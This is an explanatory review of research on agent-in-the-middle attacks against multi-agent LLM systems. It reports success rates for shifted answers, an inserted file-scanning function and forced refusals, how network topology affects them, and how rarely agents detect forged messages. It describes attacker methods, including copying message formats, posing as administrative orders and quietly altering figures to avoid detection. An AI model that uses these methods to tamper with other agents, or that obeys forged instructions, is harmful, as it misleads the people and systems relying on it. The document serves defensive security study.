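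AutoGen lets a developer program the conversation between agents freely, while Camel organises it as an exchange between a "user" and an "assistant". The agents answered multiple-choice biology and physics questions from MMLU and wrote programs for HumanEval (164 hand-written problems) and MBPP (974 programming tasks). Each system had three to six agents. In the chain and the tree, the last agent submitted the answer. In the other two topologies, a separate language model read the whole discussion and decided the answer, so the attacker had to influence a judge whose messages they did not intercept.

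### Results by task and goal

The table shows the success rates in percent for the eight combinations of framework and topology. The averages give each combination equal weight.

| Goal | Tasks | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted answer letter | MMLU biology | 40.7 | 60 | 93.1 |
| Shifted answer letter | MMLU physics | 40.8 | 61 | 87.6 |
| Added file-scanning function | HumanEval | 76.5 | 91 | 97.6 |
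| Added file-scanning function | MBPP | 73.1 | 90 | 98.5 |
| Refusal | MMLU biology | 89.2 | 95 | 98.4 |
| Refusal | MMLU physics | 70.8 | 86 | 99.3 |
| Refusal | HumanEval | 63.8 | 85 | 95.8 |
| Refusal | MBPP | 65.8 | 77 | 87.8 |

Targeted attacks succeeded on 40.7 to 93.1 percent of MMLU questions and 73.1 to 98.5 percent of programming tasks. Denial of service succeeded on 63.8 to 99.3 percent of tasks. Much of the spread within each row comes from the topology, and chains usually have the highest attack success rate or close to it.

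He et al. write that denial of service succeeds more often than targeted attacks across all tasks, but their figures support this only for MMLU. On the programming tasks, denial of service succeeded less often than targeted attacks in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Differences of a few points mean little in these results. For example, the rate for adding the function to HumanEval programs in AutoGen's tree is 90.4 percent in the main results and 97.4 percent in a later comparison that appears to use the same setup.

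### Why agents accept an extra function more readily than a changed answer

He and colleagues attribute the gap between the two targeted goals to what the other agents are likely to notice. The file-scanning function does not interfere with the code that solves the problem, so an agent reviewing the program has little reason to remove it. A changed answer is easier to notice, because the question offers options A to D and the system is about to submit F. In the furniture example, the planner would probably object if the purchasing agent ordered tables, but it might well not notice if the agent ordered the right chairs and also sent the company's supplier list to an outside address.

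*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) supports this explanation with results from a different attack, which enters through an agent at the edge of the system and spreads from there. Instructions that fitted the agents' task generally got further than openly harmful ones, which agents more often rejected before the target received them.

However, comparing MMLU with code does not isolate this cause, because the tasks differ in other ways. Later agents can preserve a function inserted into a draft program by copying the draft, but a shifted answer letter survives only if the agent writing the final answer accepts it. The scoring for code is also lenient, because the function only has to appear in the output and does not have to be executed.

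A shift can also succeed without making the agents believe anything false about biology, as the giraffe conversation showed. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the right answer by moving back four places. An attacker who wanted a wrong but valid answer, such as B instead of A, would have to overcome the agents' knowledge of the subject, and this experiment does not show how often that would work.

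He et al. suggest that refusing is simpler for agents than performing a particular function, which fits the MMLU results but not the code results. The code results may differ because a programming agent can add a function and still do its job, but has to abandon the job to refuse.

### Two software-development systems

He et al. also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two multi-agent systems modelled on software companies. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers again tried to add the file-scanning function. They used tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and the publicly available part of SoftwareDev, a collection by MetaGPT's developers.

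MetaGPT passes work along a chain, from a product manager to an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer. ChatDev divides the work into phases, such as working out what the customer needs and writing the code, and two agents discuss each phase. Its agents include a chief executive (CEO), a chief product officer (CPO), a chief technology officer (CTO) and a programmer. The table gives the success rate for each receiver, in percent.

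| System | Receiver | SoftwareDev | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Product manager | 100.0 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| MetaGPT | Project manager | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.3 |
| MetaGPT | Engineer | 100.0 | 75.7 | 80.4 |
| ChatDev | CPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ChatDev | CEO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ChatDev | CTO | 45.4 | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 63.6 | 60.1 | 69.3 |

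MetaGPT failed in 75.7 to 100 percent of tasks. He and colleagues attribute this to its chain structure and its lack of any mechanism for monitoring or correcting messages. The quality-assurance engineer tests the program but cannot change the code, and an extra function would not make a test of the main program fail. The researchers do not explain why the failure rate on HumanEval and MBPP was lowest when they intercepted messages to the engineer, the agent that writes the code.

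The attack on ChatDev always failed when the compromised link led to the CPO or the CEO. He and colleagues examined ChatDev's implementation and concluded that it resisted because it fixes the goal and required output of each phase's discussion. When the agents analyse the customer's needs, for instance, they may discuss only what form the product should take, so an instruction to add a function is irrelevant and apparently goes no further. The attack succeeded in 45.4 to 69.3 percent of tasks when the link led to the CTO or the programmer, who take part in the coding phase, where the same instruction can go straight into the product.

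This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the limits and repeating the attack. The zeros also apply to only one goal. An attacker who wanted ChatDev to build the wrong kind of product would target the phase where this attack failed, and a false decision about the product's form would fit the required output. Similarly, an order form with fields only for quantity and price would block an instruction to send out the supplier list but let through a price limit with an extra zero.

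### The attack rebuilt with newer models

Lun and colleagues found no official code for the attack and rebuilt it from the published description. They kept both targeted goals and the attacking model that reviews its earlier instructions. They also had to solve the problem that simple versions of the attack often failed because the altered message crashed the software that received it. These crashes could make a system look resistant when it had only broken down.

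Their attacker therefore copies the format of the intercepted message, such as its structured data or the fixed blocks of text that Camel uses. It presents its demands as administrative orders, much as the original attack did. On programming tasks, it keeps the working code from the intercepted message and adds the unwanted function. The result looks like another agent's finished work, so it is closer to a forged message than the supposed product manager's argument in the earlier experiment.

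Lun and colleagues ran this attack on a chain of three MetaGPT agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, through its commercial service. With no defence, the attack succeeded on 90 percent of HumanEval tasks and 100 percent of MBPP tasks. MetaGPT's rates with GPT-4o on the same datasets had ranged from 75.7 to 99.2 percent, so the newer model gave no visible protection.

The two experiments are not a controlled comparison of models, because the number of agents, the attacker's method and the definition of success all changed. Lun and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final output is incorrect, but a program can solve its problem correctly and also list the user's files. The very high success rates suggest that they count such a program as incorrect.

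Lun and colleagues' results with Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model that they ran on their own hardware, show how much other factors can matter. In AutoGen, the attack succeeded on every programming task in every topology. In Camel, with the same model and problems, it succeeded on only 16.4 to 59.1 percent, although the original attack had reached 73.1 to 98.5 percent there with GPT-4o. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the rates ranged from 1.4 to 89.8 percent across both frameworks. They do not explain the gap between AutoGen and Camel, and they call the size of these rates without defenses "indicative" because it depends on how they rebuilt the attack.

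### When a stronger model helps

He and colleagues report that systems running a stronger GPT model resist the attack better, and that an attacker with a stronger model succeeds more often. Both claims come from one comparison of three GPT models, and its figures conflict with the main results.

Chen and colleagues give clearer evidence on recent models because they ran the same tasks with and without an attack. One agent turned a request about access rights, financial approvals or supplier contracts into a structured list of requirements. A hostile relay altered one requirement, and a later agent made the final decision. The table shows how often, in percent, the system committed to a decision that broke one of the original requirements.

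| Model | Tasks | No attack | One requirement altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 12 | 0 | 58.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 2.8 | 83.3 |
| gemma-4-12b | 36 | 8.3 | 100 |

All three models reliably met the original requirement when the message arrived intact, but usually broke it when the message had been altered. An agent that follows its instructions carefully will also follow altered ones carefully. The failure rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 56.2 to 91.7 percent, a smaller increase than for the other three only because it already failed so often without an attack.

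GPT-5.6-luna had the lowest failure rate under attack, at 58.3 percent, but that is seven failures in only 12 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 81 percent. The model is OpenAI's low-cost version of GPT-5.6, and Chen and colleagues did not test the flagship.

No published experiment appears to have intercepted messages between agents running the strongest models of 2026. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) comes closest. It gave agents short fictional passages and asked a question with two possible answers, such as which of two characters designed a treaty. An attacking agent argued for the wrong answer in conversation with a worker agent. The worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator agent, which gave the final answer without seeing the passage or the attacker's argument.

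The five aggregators included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of its family. None gave a wrong answer when the worker was honest, but they were wrong in 94.7 to 98.0 percent of cases when an attacker had manipulated the worker. When the aggregators could read the original passage, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the worker still passed on false conclusions.

An attacker on the link between worker and aggregator could deliver the same false report without first persuading the worker. But the aggregator has almost no chance of success in this experiment, because the story is fictional and the report is the only evidence the aggregator has. Believing the report is therefore reasonable. The result shows that a capable model cannot make up for missing information, but it is weak evidence about receivers that can check a message against another source.

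Wang and Mannby also tested such a check in Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, by planting forged records among genuine files. In Claude Code, Opus 5 accepted one type of forgery in 1 of 180 trials when it searched the files itself, and in 75 of 180 when it had to rely on a report from the smaller Haiku 4.5. The reports often failed to mention that the record had no stated source, which was the clue that it was forged.

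In these trials, the forgeries that worked looked like ordinary records, while explicit instructions to the reading agent failed everywhere the researchers tried them. If the same holds for messages between agents, a message from a supposed product manager announcing a new rule may affect current models less than it affected GPT-4o, but a quietly altered figure would still work.

Studies of indirect prompt injection also find large differences between models. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), such attacks succeeded 12.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 65.0 percent against GPT-5.2 when both ran in the same agent software. Limited capability can also lower the rate. An open model with 120 billion parameters had a rate of 30.9 percent, lower than the GPT models, because it handled long inputs poorly and missed some of the hidden instructions.

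*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent. The near-total failure of MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore be a poor guide to how other models would perform.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's structure matters more than its model. They ran a simulated ten-agent pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. In the attack most like a forged message, an impostor answered in place of a legitimate agent, and the other agents accepted and forwarded its output in 76 to 78 percent of runs across all three models.

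That consistency is striking, but it describes how far the false output spread, not how it affected the final answer. Accuracy fell less under this attack than under the others because reviewing agents later in the pipeline filtered out some of the false content. The study is weak evidence for a general rule. It used only 20 tasks, and it calls injection through retrieved content the most effective of its four attacks while reporting the lowest success rates for it, 61 to 72 percent.

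A stronger receiving model seems to help most when it can check the message against its instructions, its own knowledge or the original source. A stronger purchasing agent would more reliably refuse to pay an unknown account, but it would have no better way to detect that an attacker had raised the spending limit.

### Damage to an output and damage in the world

In the experiments with intercepted messages, the damage doesn't extend beyond the system's output. HumanEval and MBPP tasks end when the system delivers a program, and the attack counts as a success even if nobody runs the file-scanning function. Running it would only save a list of names on the same computer and send nothing to the attacker. Chen and colleagues set their tasks in business departments, but the agents only choose whole-number settings in an artificial problem. No agent in these tests could spend money, change anyone's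 permissions or store a false instruction in memory for later tasks.

An attack's success rate is a poor measure of the loss it causes. If the attacker makes the purchasing agent refuse 99 percent of orders, the manager will notice almost immediately and can buy the chairs by telephone. If the attacker instead raises the spending limit and the agent overspends by $17,000 on 40 percent of orders, the average loss is $6,800 per order, and the manager may not find out until the invoices arrive.

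An attacker who stays on the link can also try again on each task. The lowest success rate in the main experiment by He and colleagues was 40.7 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in three tasks is about 79 percent (1 − 0.593³), if the outcomes are independent. If the purchasing agent saves the false limit in lasting memory, it may keep overspending after the attacker has gone. Tests that treat each task separately cannot detect this.

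The same tests can also overstate the danger. A company may require a person to approve large orders, or its ordering tool may reject anything above 2,000 dollars. An attack would still count as a success if the agent tried to place such an order, even though the company would lose nothing.

The legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* come closer to this kind of harm, though they use planted content instead of intercepted messages. One of the most effective attacks changed an email's recipient so that confidential legal correspondence went to an unauthorised person. It succeeded in up to 88.2 percent of cases with GPT-5.2.

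## How the link's position and the network's shape change the damage

The damage from an altered message depends on which agents handle the text afterwards and what else those agents have read. An attacker who raises the spending limit in the message to the purchasing agent gets an order for expensive chairs, while the same change in a copy that only the reporting agent reads would produce a confusing report but no order.

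### How altered text travels

He and colleagues tested four topologies, and each gives the later agents a different view of the task.

In the three-agent chain, only the first agent receives the question directly. It sends its analysis to the second agent, the second sends its own analysis to the third, and the third writes the final answer. The attacker intercepts the message from the first agent to the second. The third agent never sees the first agent's analysis, and it sees only as much of the question as the second agent repeats.

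In the tree, two pairs of "child" agents discuss the question, and each pair reports to its own "parent". The two parents then discuss the reports and decide on the answer. The attacker intercepts the messages to one child and loses all control once that child's pair has reported. The other pair, whose messages the attacker never intercepts, reports to the other parent.

In the complete graph, three agents debate in a fixed speaking order, and a separate judge model reads the discussion and decides. If an agent speaks after the receiver, it reads the receiver's misled contribution but also what the first speaker wrote.

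The random graph has four agents and a judge. The software draws new links and a new speaking order for every question, so the receiver may speak early on one question and last on the next.

The four systems have three, six, three and four agents, so a difference between them is never purely a difference in shape.

### A simple model of survival

As an illustration, suppose that every agent that handles the altered content afterwards corrects it with probability q, independently of the others. The content then survives d agents with probability

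S(d) = (1 − q)^d

If each agent independently has a 20 percent chance of removing the tampering (q = 0.2), the tampering survives one agent 80 percent of the time, three agents 51 percent and ten agents 11 percent. In this model, longer chains are therefore safer.

The formula holds only if every alteration is equally easy to correct, which is unrealistic. Suppose that nobody downstream can correct half of the alterations, because the agents have nothing to compare them with, and that each agent corrects the other half with probability 0.4. The average probability of correction is still 0.2, and 80 percent of alterations still survive the first agent. But 61 percent survive three agents and 50 percent survive ten, because only the uncorrectable alterations are left. A changed spending limit is uncorrectable if the limit appears only in the planner's message.

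The formula also assumes that agents judge independently and that a correction is permanent. Agents that run on the same model are likely to miss the same errors, and agents in a discussion persuade each other. In the giraffe conversation, the first solver adopted the false encryption rule, so the final agent heard it from two colleagues instead of one. A corrected error can also come back if an agent still believes it and repeats it.

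*Don't Trust Your Upstream* uses a model at the opposite extreme, with no correction at all. Every agent has a contamination value T between 0 and 1. At each step the model averages the values of the agents that write to agent i, and raises the average to a power p greater than 1:

Iᵢ(t) = (average T of the agents writing to i at t − 1)^p

Tᵢ(t) = Tᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − Tᵢ(t − 1)) · Iᵢ(t)

With p = 1.4, the value in the paper's worked example, an agent whose only source is fully contaminated reaches a contamination level of 1 in one step. An agent with one contaminated source and one clean one reaches 0.38 after one step and 0.61 after two, if the sources don't change. Clean sources slow the contamination but never remove it, so the model can't represent one agent correcting another's error. The model does capture how several misled agents can jointly mislead another, which the survival formula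 leaves out. The researchers use it to plan a route for planted web content and do not fit it to intercepted messages.

Altered text also travels only if the next agent has a reason to pass it on. The same study first tried two published attacks that had succeeded against single agents in up to 76.7 percent of trials, but neither made any of three multi-agent systems carry out a harmful action. In LangManus, whose agents form roughly a chain, a malicious command reached the browsing agent but went no further.

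### Later messages did more harm

Topologies differ most clearly when the attacker is trying to shift the answer letter. On MMLU biology questions in AutoGen, the attack by He and colleagues succeeded on 93.1 percent of questions in the chain, 40.7 percent in the tree, 43.9 percent in the complete graph and 51.5 percent in the random graph. They say the chain is vulnerable because its messages flow only one way, and that layers and discussion help the tree and the complete graph resist the attack.

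They then moved the attack to a different receiver in the same topology. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the shifted letter on the same biology questions.

| Framework | Tree, child | Tree, parent | Complete graph, second speaker | Complete graph, third speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 40.7 | 67.4 | 43.9 | 95.3 |
| Camel | 68.2 | 96.5 | 48.7 | 97.2 |

The paper contradicts itself on Camel's figures for the child and the second speaker, which its main results give the other way round. The corresponding refusal rates agree throughout the paper, so somebody probably swapped the two numbers. Success rises sharply with the later position in both versions, but the figures don't establish which of the two topologies is safer in Camel.

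The receiver's position mattered more than the topology. With the third speaker as receiver, the complete graph did slightly worse than the chain, at 95.3 percent against 93.1. The chain therefore did poorly in the main results partly because of where the attacker was placed. The chain's receiver is one step from the final answer, while the child in the tree is several steps away.

These figures allow a rough test of the survival formula, since the model, the questions and the attacker's instructions stayed the same. In the tree, content from the child has to survive the other child and both parents, while content from a parent has to survive only the other parent. The fall from 67.4 to 40.7 percent over those two extra agents gives a q of about 0.22. In the complete graph, one extra speaker lowers the rate from 95.3 to 43.9 percent, which gives a q of about 0.54. In the chain, q can't be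 higher than 0.07, because the altered answer survived the last agent in at least 93.1 percent of cases. The calculation ignores repeated turns in the debates and differences between the messages the second and third speakers receive. Even so, no single value of q comes close to fitting all three networks.

The extra speaker in the complete graph corrects the error about half the time, while the last agent in the chain almost never does, even though both are GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that the extra speaker reads the first speaker's correct analysis alongside the false rule, whereas the last agent in the chain reads only the second agent's message.

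Position mattered much less when the agents had no reason to object. The file-scanning function ended up in 96.3 to 98.7 percent of HumanEval programs at every position tested. The refusal rate on biology questions stayed between 93.3 and 99.1 percent, and the rate on HumanEval rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points when the attacker moved to the later receiver.

A later link is not always better for the attacker, either. In MetaGPT's chain, the attack on HumanEval and MBPP was least successful against the engineer, the last receiver that He and colleagues tried.

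The random graph was the only topology that clearly lowered success rates for the file-scanning function, to between 73.1 and 82.6 percent, compared with more than 90 percent in the other topologies. He and colleagues suggest this is because the random graph has one more unaffected agent than the complete graph, and because the receiver communicates more on some questions than on others. They also write that the attack does worse in the random graph than in the complete graph, but on biology questions in AutoGen it did better, at 51.5 percent against 43.9. This may be because the random speaking order sometimes makes the receiver the last to speak, but that is only a guess, since the attack did worse in the random graph on physics questions.

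### A later experiment with a different ranking

Lun and colleagues rebuilt the attack for Gemma-4-31B and found a very different pattern. The table compares success rates for the shifted answer letter, in percent.

| Study | Agents' model and questions | Framework | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o, biology | AutoGen | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
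| He and colleagues | GPT-4o, biology | Camel | 81.7 | 48.7 or 68.2 | 68.2 or 48.7 | 52.4 |
| Lun and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B, science and mathematics | AutoGen | 20.1 | 57.9 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Lun and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B, science and mathematics | Camel | 89.8 | 1.4 | 26.6 | 3.1 |

In AutoGen, the chain went from the most vulnerable topology to the least. In Camel, it stayed the most vulnerable by a wide margin, while the attack almost never worked in the tree or the random graph. Lun and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer a system's robustness from its communication structure. They used 707 questions, so the sampling error of each rate is at most 4 percentage points, too small to explain these differences.

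The chain was safest only on multiple-choice questions in AutoGen, so the disagreement is limited to that result, which needs explaining. In Camel, the chain also had the highest rate on both sets of programming tasks. It reached 54.1 percent on MBPP, where no other topology exceeded 21.5 percent, and 59.1 percent on HumanEval, where none exceeded 37.8 percent. In AutoGen, every topology reached 100 percent on programming tasks, so they can't be ranked.

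Gemma-4-31B ran in both frameworks, yet the chain was the safest topology in one and the most vulnerable in the other. A change of model cannot explain this difference on its own, though it might in combination with the frameworks' different prompts. The earlier ranking isn't specific to GPT-4o either. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* repeated the attack on agents powered by Llama-3.1-70B, averaging over the three levels of persuasiveness. On biology questions, the attack succeeded 71.5 percent of the time in a chain, 57.8 percent in a debate among equals with a judge, and 47.6 percent in a hierarchy. The order was the same for physics and mathematics.

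Lun and colleagues used a broad set of science and mathematics questions instead of biology alone, but this difference is unlikely to explain why the chain moved from first place to last. The chain also did worst on physics for GPT-4o, and on both physics and mathematics for Llama.

Lun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the manipulation made the final answer incorrect, whereas He and colleagues look for the shifted letter. The broader definition could help explain the rise from 43.9 to 83.7 percent in the complete graph. It should not lower the rate in the chain, except possibly through outputs such as "the answer is A, encrypted as E". That output is a success for He and colleagues, but a grader that looks for the correct letter might accept it as a right answer.

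Lun and colleagues do not state which agent receives the altered messages in each topology. In the GPT-4o experiment, moving the attack by one speaker changed the rate in the complete graph by 51 points, more than the difference between the two studies for that graph. If their attacker targeted a late speaker, a rate of 83.7 percent would be unsurprising. A different choice of link explains the chain result less well, because the chain has only two links and attacking the later one should do at least as much damage as attacking the one that He and colleagues chose.

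In the study by He and colleagues, only the first agent in the chain received the question. If the rebuilt AutoGen chain passed the original question or the earlier conversation to every agent, the last agent could have worked out the biology for itself and ignored the false rule. That would account for the 20.1 percent rate, and for the difference from Camel if Camel's chain passed on less. This seems the most promising explanation, but nobody has published a test that runs the same chain with and without the original question in the last agent's context.

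The newer attack relies on copying each message's format, which may have worked better in some frameworks and topologies than in others. With random sampling turned off, a quirk in one agent's prompt would also affect nearly every question in the same way. Rates as extreme as 1.4 and 89.8 percent may reflect such quirks more than general properties of trees and chains.

The effect of the architecture also depends on the attack method. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* proposes a subtler attack, which succeeded against the same Llama agents on 77.6 to 81.3 percent of biology questions in every architecture. On physics and mathematics, it succeeded most often in the hierarchy. A structure that helps expose an obviously false rule may therefore do little against an attacker who avoids stating one.

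A developer therefore can't apply either study's ranking of topologies to another system. The effect of position within one topology is better supported, because He and colleagues changed only the receiver, but the evidence comes from one laboratory and one model.

### Earlier studies of structure

Before anyone tested interception, researchers had studied which structures cope best with a bad agent. Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty, or put errors into the messages it sent, in six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Average performance dropped by 5.5 percent in hierarchical systems, 10.5 percent in flat ones and 23.7 percent in linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' smaller drop to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same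 subtask.

That explanation fits the difference between the chain and the complete graph in AutoGen, but the comparison includes only two systems per structure, and those systems differ in other ways too. In both linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the only agent after it was a tester. In one hierarchical system, the faulty agent was one of two debaters in front of a judge. One linear and one flat system could handle only programming, the task on which errors did the most harm, so the averages may also reflect a different mix of tasks.

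The papers also label network shapes differently. Huang and colleagues call a debate with a judge hierarchical, while He and colleagues use a judge in their complete graph and reserve "tree" for layers of parents and children. The claim that hierarchy resists errors best can therefore refer to different designs in different papers.

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that star graphs, in which one central agent connects all the others, were more susceptible to attack than other topologies. The study is among those that He and colleagues class as turning a legitimate agent malicious. Its result is a reason to look closely at the messages that reach a central agent, but the study does not measure the effect of altering them.

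Tests on newer models make a universal ranking look still less likely. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) gave harmful tasks to systems in which an orchestrating agent directs specialists. With Qwen3-VL, the star was the riskiest, with harmful outcomes in 37 percent of cases, compared with 20 to 21 percent for the chain and the mesh (in which agents write to each other directly). With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the mesh was the riskiest, at 36 percent. GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3 percent in every topology, so topology made little difference. The danger in these tests came from the task itself rather than from an altered message, and a model that refuses harmful tasks could still obey a plausible but false budget.

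### A second path to the evidence

The best recent evidence on why structure matters comes from simulated accidents rather than attacks. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, truncated and corrupted messages between AutoGen agents. They used 100 tasks, such as managing a web shop and repairing software, and three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

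Their sequential system passes work from a planner to a worker, then to a verifier, and finally to a decider. The hierarchical system replaces the planner, verifier and decider with one supervisor. The system they call flat adds a direct link to the sequential one, carrying the worker's evidence to the decider. This link branches off before the point where the researchers damage the message.

With a fault in place, the flat system completed 53.0 percent of tasks, the sequential system 3.3 percent and the hierarchical system 3.2 percent. The hierarchy gave no protection here because all the evidence still reached the supervisor by one path. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts some tasks as failures if the required evidence is missing, even when the answer is right.

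The gap between the systems depended on where the fault occurred. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted the message that hands over the worker's finished evidence, the flat system's success rate was 41 to 42 points higher than that of the other two. When they corrupted an earlier message, such as the request to the worker or the result of a tool call, the difference was less than one point, because the same bad message then affected both paths.

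Occasionally a system recovered without a second path. In web administration tasks, the worker reads pages in a loop and may open the same table again. Zhou and colleagues followed 110 runs with DeepSeek in which a message returning such data had gone missing. The worker later received another table in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. This would appear as a high q in the survival formula, but the agents recovered because they received the information again.

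On the same set of faulty runs, switching to the flat system fixed 19.3 to 27.0 percent of the failures, while swapping the model fixed only 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

An attack is harder to withstand than an accidental fault, because the attacker can choose the link and write a plausible message. The second path was also least effective against the faults most like tampering. Messages with corrupted or missing content caused about 95 percent of the flat system's remaining silent failures, in which the agents continue without any sign of trouble.

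In the furniture example, the planner could send the spending limit to the reporting agent as well as the purchasing agent, but that would expose the overspending only after the order was placed. To prevent the loss, a second copy would have to reach the purchasing agent or whatever approves its orders. If the attacker alters the manager's request before the planner reads it, both copies will contain the same wrong limit.

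## Whether receiving agents notice that the sender has changed

A purchasing agent that receives its spending limit by only one route can still check whether the message fits its apparent sender, the planner. A forged message may contradict something the planner wrote last week or claim an authority the planner never had. Far fewer studies measure whether agents notice such signs than whether they obey the message.

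### What noticing requires

The purchasing agent first needs a record of the planner's usual writing style and requests. If its context holds thirty earlier orders, none above 3,000 dollars, a limit of 20,000 dollars stands out. If the software starts each order with an empty context, the agent has no earlier messages to compare with the new one.

The new message must also differ from that record in some way the agent can see:

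- Its position may differ, as when the planner insisted on 2,000 dollars this morning and now allows 20,000.
- Its role may differ, as when the planner, which only passes on requests, announces a new company policy.
- Its style may differ, as when an agent that writes short lists suddenly sends polite paragraphs.
- Its knowledge may differ, as when the planner asks which suppliers finance has blocked, although it sent that list itself a day earlier.

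An attacker who only adds a zero to a purchase limit leaves the sender's role, style and knowledge unchanged. The sender's position does change, but the receiving agent can tell only if an earlier message gave a limit for the same purchase.

An agent that can see a difference still needs a reason to check it. Managers sometimes raise budgets, and an agent told to buy chairs quickly will normally accept a higher limit. Finally, the agent needs an alternative to obeying, such as holding the order and asking the finance department. Asking the planner is less useful if the attacker controls the link that carries the question or the reply, because the attacker can then confirm the false limit.

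In the main experiments on the agent-in-the-middle attack, the receiving agent rarely has much earlier behaviour from the sender to compare a message with. In the chain that He and colleagues tested, the receiver has none, because it gets only one message per task. Agents in the debates read several messages from each other, but all within a single question.

### Why attack success is an indirect answer

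A receiver can notice a change in the sender and still comply. The purchasing agent might write that the new budget is unusual for the planner and then place the order, and a success rate would count this the same as a case where the agent noticed nothing. A receiver can also resist an attack without suspecting anything. If it refuses to pay an unknown account because its instructions forbid such payments, the attack fails, but the agent still believes that the planner made the request, so it won't warn anyone and will trust the next forged message just as much.

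He et al. say that discussion lets unaffected agents detect and challenge malicious requests, but they measured only final outputs and did not count how often an agent voiced a suspicion. An agent that defended the right answer to a biology question may have known the answer without suspecting the sender.

### Tests with an edited conversation

No published experiment appears to have altered a link between agents and measured how often the receiver noticed. The closest evidence comes from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested whether a model could detect prefilling, which means inserting text into a conversation as if the model had written it.

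The first experiment used harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, that a model had answered the same way in all seven phrasings. In the version most relevant here, the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply that argued for the other option, then asked the model for its final answer. They counted a return to its usual preference as resistance. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its earlier replies had been inserted, and counted a yes as detection.

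Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 9 percent of these inserted replies, with no false alarms on untouched conversations. It resisted without detecting in 28 percent of cases and detected without resisting in 4 percent. By subtraction, it did both in about 5 percent and neither in about 63 percent. Someone who saw only the final answers would count about a third of the attempts as failures, but the model detected the inserted text in few of those.

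Detection by Opus 4.5 depended mainly on the style of the inserted text, while resistance depended mainly on its argument. When another model reworded the text but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose almost fivefold and resistance did not clearly change. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose about 32-fold and the odds of detection less than twofold. The two other Claude models showed a similar pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash reacted to the argument and not to the style. The other four models hardly ever detected the inserted text.

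If receivers treat colleagues' messages the same way, the purchasing agent might recognise a clumsy forgery when asked about it but still follow the plausible limit it contains. It might also reject an outrageous request that perfectly imitates the planner's style without doubting that the planner sent it. Wang and colleagues found that imitating the model's own replies reduced detection, which suggests that copying the sender's style would help an attacker avoid detection.

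### One speaker replaced by another

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to noticing that a colleague has changed, because the tested models had written none of the original conversation. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public collections. In most versions of each, they replaced one of the assistant's replies with text from another source, usually a different language model. They then asked 14 models how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that the reply came from a different source than the assistant's other replies. This tests whether models can judge a reply's consistency with the speaker's past, although the speaker is an assistant talking to a user and not an agent in a team.

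They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen replaced reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.34 |

GPT-4o, which powered the agents in most of the original attack experiments, tended to rate replaced replies as slightly less suspicious than genuine ones. In one conversation about crime near a Virginia address, the assistant had written short, casual sentences until a long, formal list from GPT-4o-mini replaced one of its replies. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the list a suspicion rating of 85, citing the sudden change in style, while GPT-4o-mini gave it 10 and described it as consistent with the earlier messages.

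Even the best score would be hard to use as an alarm. The gap between the ratings of genuine and replaced replies for Opus 4.6 was 1.2 standard deviations. If both groups followed a normal distribution with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine replies would catch about 33 percent of replaced ones. If an attacker replaced one reply in 1,000, that threshold would produce about 150 false alarms for every replaced reply it caught.

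These figures also come from models that had been asked to look for a replacement. When Wang and colleagues instead told the same models to continue the same conversations naturally, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its continuations. In one conversation about a person who denied the Holocaust, they had replaced a reply with a passage about an unrelated software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated that passage 100 out of 100 when asked to look for a replacement, but when told to continue, it carried on with the original subject and did not mention the passage.

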